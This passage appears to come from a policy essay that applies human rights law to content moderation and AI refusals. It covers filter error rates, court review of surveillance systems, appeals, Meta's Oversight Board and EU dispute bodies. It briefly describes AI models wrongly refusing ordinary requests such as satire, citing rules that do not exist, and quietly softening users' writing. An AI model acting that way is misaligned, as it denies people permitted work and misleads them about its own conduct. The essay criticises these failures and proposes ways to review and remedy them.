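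Emma Llansó, a free-expression advocate then at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued in *No Amount of "AI" in Content Moderation Will Solve Filtering's Prior-Restraint Problem* (2020) that better accuracy would solve only part of the problem with filters. Even an accurate filter requires all speech to pass an inspection before anyone can hear it, and nobody considers the particular case. According to Vargas's *The digital prior restraints* (2025), civil society groups, academics, internet pioneers and the UN Special Rapporteur have objected to upload filters on the same ground.

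In their joint paper, Llansó and her colleagues also doubted that the tools were accurate enough. The same words can mean different things in different contexts, and a global service has to handle any subject in almost any dialect. Perspective's own developers advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Llansó and her colleagues recommended that no law require automated moderation.

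Language models have since become far better at reading context, and a chatbot can ask what a speech is for before it decides. This addresses much of the complaint about accuracy. Llansó's point about prior inspection is harder to apply to a chatbot, because all of its answers come before publication. The demand that somebody be able to review the particular case still applies, even if only afterwards.

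Douek shares the worry that companies will use error rates as an excuse. In 2020 a militia used a Facebook event page to call people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called the failure to remove the page an "operational mistake". Journalists then learned that users had reported the event 455 times, which made up 66% of all reports about events that day. Missing one page might be bad luck, but ignoring two-thirds of a day's event reports shows that something was wrong with the system. The public could see this only because journalists had obtained the figures.

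An error rate measures how well a company applies its rule, but the rule may be bad. A filter built to block jokes about the president would have a false positive rate of zero if it blocked nothing else. Meta's one or two mistakes in ten were also mistakes under Meta's own policies. A company therefore has to justify its rule before a low error rate can count in its favour.

### When courts review whole systems

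Human rights courts usually hear individuals' complaints, but they have found ways to review a system as a whole. The leading example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). British intelligence services intercepted huge quantities of international communications and searched them using "selectors", such as email addresses. They could not have justified each interception individually, and most people whose messages they collected never knew.

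The judges did not forbid bulk interception but said they would make a "global assessment" of how the regime operated, including any evidence of actual abuse. A state must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, obtain approval from a body independent of the government at the start, and submit to independent supervision during the operation and review afterwards. The court listed eight matters that national law must define, including the grounds for interception, the procedure for examining material, the time limits and the supervisors' powers. A regime could be acceptable despite a weakness on one point, such as broad grounds for interception, if the other safeguards were strong enough to compensate.

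The British regime failed this review. A minister approved the warrants, the applications did not name the categories of selectors, and analysts could use a selector tied to an identifiable person without prior internal approval. The judges unanimously found a violation of the right to private life, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

The court still required safeguards for individuals. The services had to justify and record every selector linked to an identifiable person, and someone else had to verify the justification beforehand. Anyone who suspected interception also had to have access to an independent body that could give binding orders, even if the services had never notified them.

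This is a good answer to the claim that human rights law can only look at one case at a time, but it doesn't show that the Article 19 test permits a particular rate of wrongful blocks. The case was mainly about privacy, and a person whose email is intercepted can still send it. The court also gave states a wide "margin of appreciation", or leeway, in deciding whether to run such a system, which the UN Human Rights Committee refuses them under Article 19. The court examined safeguards but didn't ask what proportion of the intercepted messages were useless.

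The EU's Court of Justice came closer to addressing error rates in 2022, in a case about the automatic screening of air passengers for possible terrorists and serious criminals. It ruled that states must limit their screening powers to what is strictly necessary, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The judges had European Commission figures showing that the automated analysis had wrongly identified five of every six people it flagged, the digital rights group EDRi reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*. That is almost exactly the proportion in the example above. EDRi thought this should have been enough to show that the screening was unsuitable.

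The court disagreed. Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), by Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, explains that the court accepted that many false positives can make a system disproportionate, but relied on human officials to check each match before passing it on. The court required the officials' judgement to prevail over the computer's. It also required the criteria to include facts that count in a passenger's favour, and said a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. It never said how many false positives would be too many, and did not address the base-rate problem, although the parties raised it at the hearing. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials facing thousands of false matches will review them properly, because people tend to trust a computer's suggestion, especially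 one that fits their prejudices.

An AI company can't easily use human review before acting on a match, the safeguard that led the court to accept passenger screening. At two minutes each, reviewing the strict filter's 59,450 daily blocks would take about 250 people working eight-hour days. They would be reading private conversations, and most users would have left before the review ended. A wrongful block also affects a user immediately, whereas a passenger cleared by an official may never notice the false match. Without prior human review, the company needs either a much lower error rate or a much better reason for the rule than the court asked of governments.

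### Limits on the system and appeals in severe cases

A combined review would assess most decisions in aggregate and the most serious ones individually. Before turning on a filter, the company would state the filter's aim, the settings it had tested and the error rates at each, so that outsiders could check its chosen ratio of false positives to false negatives. It would also set ceilings on the false positive rate, overall and for each language and sensitive subject. If the rate for Khmer exceeded its ceiling, for example, the company would have to repair the filter, loosen it or turn it off for Khmer. The acceptable ceiling would depend on the harm the filter is meant to prevent, since a rate that is tolerable for chemical weapons may be far too high for insults.

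Douek says it is still unclear how specific such a justification should be. A company could defend its hate speech rules as a whole, defend its treatment of white nationalism separately, or do so country by country. She thinks the answer depends on the subject, since hate speech varies more with culture than fake accounts do. For a model, a sensible minimum is a separate justification for any subject on which its error rate differs sharply from the average.

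Individual review should cover decisions that a user can't easily get around. Someone whose recipe the filter blocks can reword the request and would rarely bother to appeal, but someone who loses an account, or whose conversation the company reports to the police, needs a person to look at the facts. *Big Brother Watch* suggests a further category. A rule triggered by a particular person's name, such as a king's, resembles a selector linked to an individual. The company should justify each such rule in writing, and someone other than its author should approve it before it takes effect.

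Appeals alone would miss most mistakes, since users often don't know that a filter was responsible. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that correcting individual errors is too slow and passive a way to govern such a system, and that lawmakers should look at the decisions companies make when they design it. An appeal can still reveal a design fault. If the novelist wins her appeal, the company should find out how many other novelists the filter has been blocking.

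The company needs data for all this, and some of it is easy to collect. If reviewers examine a random sample of 1,000 of the strict filter's blocks, they can estimate the share that were mistakes to within about two percentage points. A company that has never done such a review can hardly claim that its filter is proportionate. Ideally, the reviewers would not know which setting the company preferred, and some of them would come from outside the company.

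The misses are much harder to count. In the example, the filter lets through 500 bad requests among almost 10 million, or about one in 20,000, so a random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain only about one. The company can also check requests that the filter nearly blocked, and send in bad requests of its own to see how many get through. Both methods give a rougher answer than a random sample would, because real offenders may behave differently. Reading more conversations would improve the estimate but would intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

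Douek wants regulators to check companies' figures and systems, as independent auditors check whether banks have proper controls, rather than punish individual mistakes. Fining a company for each harmful post it misses would make it block more posts, because it gains almost nothing from any one lawful post. An AI company that had to pay for every dangerous answer but not for wrongful refusals would likewise refuse more requests.

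An auditor would also have to check which requests a company counts when it calculates its false positive rate. A company can lower the rate without making fewer errors if it counts millions of automated requests to sort invoices among the harmless ones. The rate for political writing should be calculated as a share of the requests for political writing.

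## Review and remedy without a court

An auditor can check how an AI company counts its errors, but a poet whose request the company refused needs someone to hear his complaint and provide a remedy. Courts have that role when a government restricts expression.

### What a court adds

Article 19 sets conditions for restricting expression, and a court can make a government meet them. The judges are independent, so a ministry that bans a news story does not also decide whether the ban was lawful. They can compel evidence, such as the memo that shows why the ministry acted, and their orders bind the ministry. They publish reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal and anyone else can criticise. Their decisions serve as precedents that other journalists can rely on in later cases.

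Human rights bodies often lack some of these powers. The UN Human Rights Committee could not make Angola reply to Marques's complaint, and it cannot force a state to follow its findings. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* compares a company-funded reviewer with international human rights courts, which also depend on their creators' support and receive more complaints than they can handle. A reviewer can therefore be useful without every power of a court. But a company can usually stop supporting a body it set up, whereas Angola could not have abolished the Committee to avoid losing the case.

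### The laws companies already answer to

Critics sometimes claim that technology companies answer to no court. In fact, several kinds of law apply to them.

Contract law lets a user sue a company that closes an account in breach of its own terms, and German courts also require the company to give the user notice and a hearing. Consumer law in the EU and elsewhere forbids unfair terms and misleading advertising. If a company advertised a neutral assistant but secretly instructed it not to criticize the governing party, a consumer authority could treat the advertisement as deceptive. Discrimination law in many countries forbids businesses from turning customers away because of race or religion, so a developer could be liable if its assistant wrote wedding speeches for Christians but not for Muslims. These laws much less often protect customers' political opinions.

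Product liability law makes producers pay for harm from defective products. A new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies over her son's death rested partly on product liability claims.

None of these laws requires a refusal to be necessary. Terms of use rarely promise a particular answer, so a company that refuses to write the poet's satire has probably not breached its contract. Product liability covers injury, property damage and, under the new directive, destroyed data, but not a refusal to write a poem. Even if the poet won, he might recover only the price of a month's subscription, which is less than a lawyer charges for an hour. He needs a procedure that costs less than a lawsuit and takes his freedom of expression into account.

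### Appeals to the company itself

Under Principle 31 of the Guiding Principles, such a procedure should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights, and a source of continuous learning. "Equitable" means that people who complain have fair access to information and advice. A company that runs its own procedure should also consult the people meant to use it. The UN's commentary adds that a company can't legitimately both be the subject of a complaint and decide the outcome alone. It should look for an agreed solution, and if the complaint needs a ruling, an independent third party should give one.

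These criteria overlap only partly with the functions of a court. Under them, the company should learn from complaints, which a court has no particular duty to make a losing party do. They don't require binding orders or a power to compel evidence.

Internal appeals are the most accessible procedure. By the European Commission's count, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms under the Digital Services Act, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. No court system could have handled so many. The reversals show that a second review often changes the result, but 30% is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people appeal the ones they think are wrong.

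The Commission also found that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. In nearly every case, then, the company that hears the appeal also wrote the rule. It can correct a moderator who misread the rule, but it has little reason to find that the rule itself is unnecessary. Under principle 31, somebody else should decide the case if the company rejects the appeal.

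### A reviewer that Meta pays for

Meta has gone furthest in voluntarily providing an outside reviewer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg suggested a structure "almost like a Supreme Court" for his company, and the Oversight Board's first members took office in 2020. Its members have included former judges, law professors, journalists and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) is the most thorough assessment of the Board. Douek explains that the Board's charter binds Meta to carry out a decision about a particular post. Meta should also apply the decision to identical posts in a similar context, if it finds that feasible. The Board's policy recommendations are advisory, and Meta only has to respond to them publicly. The charter provides no way to enforce even the binding decisions.

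Meta committed $130 million to the Board through an independent trust and added $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after a decision it dislikes. Only the trustees can remove a member. However, Meta doesn't have to renew the funding when it runs out.

Douek thinks the Board has been more independent than sceptics predicted. In one early case, Meta restored the disputed post and asked the Board to drop the matter. The Board refused, because otherwise Meta could escape review by correcting whichever cases the Board selected. In another case, the Board overturned a removal because Meta's rule itself was incompatible with human rights law.

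The Board is weaker at getting evidence. Meta may decline to answer a question if it decides that the Board does not reasonably need the information, and the Board cannot contest that decision. Meta fully answered 86% of the Board's questions in 2022, but it had earlier misled the Board about Cross-Check, a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

The Board also reviews very little of what Meta does. In its early years it issued 12 to 16 decisions a year. When Douek wrote, users could not ask it to review decisions about accounts, advertising or the ranking of posts. Its reversal figures exaggerate how often it disagrees with Meta. In 32 of the 50 cases the Board shortlisted in 2022, Meta looked again at its original decision and found it wrong. The Board counts such cases as "overturned" even though Meta and the Board agree on the result.

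### Europe's out-of-court bodies

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act gives users of all but the smallest online platforms access to an outside reviewer. National regulators certify the reviewing bodies, which must be impartial and have the necessary expertise. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven of these bodies by September 2026. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Their decisions are not binding, but platforms have to engage with them in good faith.

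Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The Dublin-based Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, mostly about Facebook and Instagram, and about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions. It reviewed the disputed content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The rate was 52% for posts that a platform had removed and 63% for posts that users wanted removed.

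In the other 7,378 cases, or 72% of the total, the platform did not send the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Users cannot learn from a default decision whether the platform was right, and the platform can ignore it. The problem is worst for account suspensions, where the Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but could review the content in fewer than 150. It agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of those it reviewed, which suggests that it would have decided many of the default cases for the platform if it had seen the content.

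Whether a decision changes anything depends heavily on the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for User Rights, a body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. TikTok ended up handling almost 90% of disputed content as User Rights had recommended, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% against Meta. The head of Appeals Centre Europe told a Polish newspaper that platforms had carried out about half of its decisions to restore or remove content in 2025 (Gazeta Prawna's *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*). He also said that X had responded to the Centre's approach by suing it for defamation in Ireland.

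The bodies' funding raises doubts about their independence. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees were meant to improve quality but now reward bodies for handling more disputes. Tech Policy Press reports that Appeals Centre Europe also started with a grant from the trust that Meta funds for the Oversight Board. But the centre's results show no obvious favour to Meta. It overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed, 47% of those on Instagram and 49% of those on TikTok.

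For the Article 19 test, the standard these bodies apply matters more than their funding. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes by reference to human rights. If the policy clearly banned satire of presidents, the poet would lose even if the ban was unnecessary.

### Yearly audits

The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditors access to its data and premises, and must either follow their recommendations or explain why it hasn't. The auditors check compliance with the Act and don't decide users' complaints.

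An outside investigation can find patterns that a user could not show by appealing the removal of one post. Meta commissioned a review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine after the Oversight Board recommended one. The reviewers concluded that unintentional bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

| Substitute | Independence | Evidence | Binding orders | Public reasons | Precedent |
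|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | None | Full access | The company can reverse itself | Rarely | None |
| Oversight Board | Considerable, with Meta's money | Meta may decline to answer | On the post, not the policy | Yes | Users cannot rely on past cases |
| Article 21 body | Certified, but platforms pay the fees | Platforms often send nothing | None | Some publish decisions | None |
| Yearly audit | An outside firm that the company pays | A legal right of access | None, but regulators can act on the findings | A published report | None |

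No outside reviewer in the table can order a company to change a rule, so a company can lose every appeal about a rule and still keep it. A constitutional court, by contrast, can often strike down a statute that fails the test.

### What an AI company's users can do

The main AI companies let users appeal bans. OpenAI's terms let users appeal through its support team if they think their account was closed by mistake. Anthropic has an appeal form and publishes figures on bans, appeals and reversals. Google lets people ask it to restore a disabled account. Each company decides these appeals itself. EU data protection law adds a right to human review when a fully automated decision seriously affects someone, which could help a banned user who needs the account for work.

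Users have less recourse against a refusal. They can usually mark the answer as bad, which gives the company data but doesn't get them a ruling. They can also reword the request or try another model. No outside body appears to hear individual complaints about refusals. The Oversight Board tested ten models in 2026, but only as research, and it has no authority over Anthropic or OpenAI. Its members have said since its early days that they would like to review other companies' decisions, so a developer that wanted an outside reviewer could approach the Board.

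The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Four months after designation, ChatGPT becomes subject to the yearly audit and the duty to assess risks to freedom of expression. But Article 21 applies only to online platforms, which store what users provide and show it to the public, so the designation does not let a ChatGPT user take a refusal to Appeals Centre Europe. A store where users publish their own customised chatbots might count as a platform, in which case a user whose chatbot the company removed could have a claim.

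The present arrangements therefore meet few of principle 31's criteria. A feedback button is accessible, but a user cannot predict what will happen after pressing it or find out what the company learned. Appeals against bans are better because the user at least gets a decision, though the company still judges its own case.

Article 21 bodies depend on the platform to send them the removed post, whereas an outside reviewer of refusals could get the request and the model's answer from the user. The user could also repeat the request with a different leader's name and submit both answers. The reviewer would still need the power to make the company disclose which filter or instruction caused the refusal.

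### A remedy when nothing was removed

A social network can restore a post it deleted, but when an AI model refuses to write a poem, there is nothing to restore. Human rights law also allows other remedies. The UN Human Rights Committee told Angola to compensate Marques for his arrest and detention and to prevent similar violations. The UN's commentary on the Guiding Principles also mentions apologies and guarantees that the harm will not happen again.

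The simplest remedy is to answer the request. If the reviewer finds that the company's rules allowed the poem, the company can run the request again with the filter off, or send it to another of its models if the refusal came from training. This would hold the company only to its own rule, so it avoids the objection that it compels speech.

Review also has to be fast. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, which is too long for someone who wants a flyer for a march on Saturday. A fast enough review would have to be mostly automatic. A second model could compare the request with the written rule within a minute, and a person could look at the cases in which the user still objected. A quick second look has already helped in Europe. Eder and colleagues report that platforms corrected themselves at the start of the process in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed.

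Sometimes the user mainly needs an accurate explanation. If a model has cited a rule that does not exist, the company can tell the user so with almost no effort, and the user then knows that another attempt might succeed.

For everyone else, the most valuable remedy is to fix the system, for example by repairing a filter. If the company discovers that its model has been softening users' satire without telling them, it should also notify those affected.

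Money is a less important remedy. A refund is fair if someone paid for a writing assistant that refused ordinary writing, but the loss from one refusal is usually tiny. A wrongful ban can cause a much larger loss. The company can restore the account, as a social network would, and should restore the user's saved conversations too.

### Legitimacy that companies have not earned

A company that builds such a procedure may mainly improve its own reputation. In her 2021 article on the limits of international law, Douek notes how quickly social media companies adopted the language of human rights, although its advocates meant it as a constraint. The companies may care about human rights, or they may expect the language to constrain them very little. If adopting human rights standards requires no real change, she writes, a company would be almost irrational to decline. She compares such adoption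 to "bluewashing", in which firms use an association with the United Nations to distract people from a poor record.

Douek also doubts that human rights law should be credited when a company explains itself well. Constitutional courts follow similar steps, and clear rules and stated reasons are ordinary requirements of fair procedure. A company should get credit for publishing its reasoning, but its decision shouldn't carry the authority of international law if international law did not determine it.

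In her 2024 article, she applies this concern to the Oversight Board. She argues that Meta wanted public trust from the Board, since it already consulted plenty of experts. The Board has no legal power, so its influence depends on its reputation. If it is too gentle, people will dismiss it as a sham, but if it is too harsh, Meta may ignore it, which would make it look weak. One member said openly that "we can't be too tough" while the experiment was new.

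In Douek's view, this gives the Board a reason to scold Meta about procedure and leave the difficult questions unanswered. In 2021 the Board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but gave Meta six months to decide what should happen next. In 2022 Meta asked whether it should keep removing false claims about Covid-19. Nine months later, the Board told it to keep the policy for now and reassess each of the 80 claims it was removing. In a case about Meta's ban on nudity, the Board told the company to define criteria that respected rights, which Douek thought was the Board's own job.

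Douek compares the Board to courts under authoritarian rulers. Such a ruler may allow judges real independence in a narrow area, because respected judges make the whole regime look lawful. She accepts that the Board is independent and does useful work. But she calls its promise of legitimacy "empty" because people can come to respect an institution without anyone showing that it has made online speech freer or safer.

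The comparison fits an AI company well. The company could let a distinguished panel rule on a dozen refusals a year but give it no authority over training, filters or system instructions. Even if the panel decided every case correctly, its rulings could leave unchanged almost everything that determines what the model will write.

### Rule by experts

In *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, Dvoskin (2023) raises a more basic objection to the project, arguing that applying human rights law to content rules moves power to experts while appearing to give it to the public.

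Her main example is a Board decision about Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, a Dutch folklore figure traditionally played in blackface. Facebook banned caricatures of Black people in blackface in August 2020 and then deleted a video showing two adults dressed as Black Pete. In April 2021 the Board said that international law would not allow a state to ban blackface in general, but held that Facebook had met its human rights responsibilities by adopting such a ban. The Board distinguished "objective harm" from "subjective offense" and relied on experts who found that blackface reinforces stereotypes and can damage people's self-esteem.

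Dvoskin argues that the same law could have supported leaving the video up, so the Board made a political choice and presented it as a finding. She does not argue that the video should have stayed up. Kaye had offered human rights law as the place to find the values of a worldwide community. If the law already contains those values, people who know the law can speak for the community without asking it. The original complaint was that companies governed public debate without the public, and on Dvoskin's account the remedy still excludes the public while adding a panel of specialists.

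Part of this criticism also applies to courts, since judges are experts who don't put their rulings to a public vote. But in a democracy, elected legislatures write most of the law that judges apply, and can change it if they dislike the results. Nobody outside Meta can amend its rules. The Board invites public comments, but commenters don't vote on the outcome. It received 9,666 comments in the Trump case, which was exceptional.

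More participation is a poor way to protect unpopular speech, but it is better suited to questions on which Article 19 allows several answers, such as whether a model should add unrequested evidence to a pupil's debate speech. Experts would still have to decide which questions those are, and Dvoskin could fairly reply that their power lies in making that decision.

Douek's and Dvoskin's criticisms are also in tension. Douek wants the Board to answer more of the hard questions, while Dvoskin doubts that a small group of specialists should answer them. A reviewer that followed Douek's advice would be more useful to the poet, but Dvoskin's objection would apply to it more strongly.

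### What changes after review

The best reply to both is that published reasons make a company easier to challenge. Dvoskin could show the tension in the Black Pete decision only because the Board had written down its reasoning. When Meta simply deletes a post, critics have nothing comparable to examine. American lawmakers have also pressured Meta by citing its refusals to follow "its own Oversight Board".

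Review has changed Meta's conduct, too. By the end of 2023 Meta had declined 50 of the Board's 251 recommendations. It translated its rules into Punjabi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages, after a case showed that no translation existed. Another case revealed that Meta had lost an internal exception to one of its policies for three years and may have wrongly removed many posts as a result. Meta also followed the Board's advice to introduce notices about government requests, a change campaigners had sought for years without success. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (2026) credits the Board with increasing transparency and influencing Meta's policies.

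Thomas Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, describes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* more than 1,000 disputes that three civil society groups brought to the Centre about harmful posts that platforms had left online. The Centre disagreed with the platforms in 68% of the cases it reviewed. The groups had already complained to the platforms about the same failures, and the decisions gave them figures to support their complaints. But Hughes says that most of the posts are still online because the platforms did not act on the decisions.

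Counts of accepted recommendations can also mislead. When the Board asked Meta to increase its investment in digital literacy, Meta promised to continue its existing programmes and recorded the recommendation as fully implemented. It rejected some of the most important requests, including one to investigate its own part in the false claims of election fraud that preceded the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Douek adds that even a real change in Meta's procedures does not prove that anyone's freedom of expression improved, and that the Board has hardly tried to find out.

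A reviewer could check the effect of its recommendations much more easily at an AI company than at Facebook, because anyone can send the same requests to the next version of a model. There is no way to rerun a year of Facebook to see how a new rule affected public debate. If a reviewer told an AI developer to stop refusing requests for flyers against kings, a researcher could repeat the Oversight Board's test and see whether the refusal rate had fallen.
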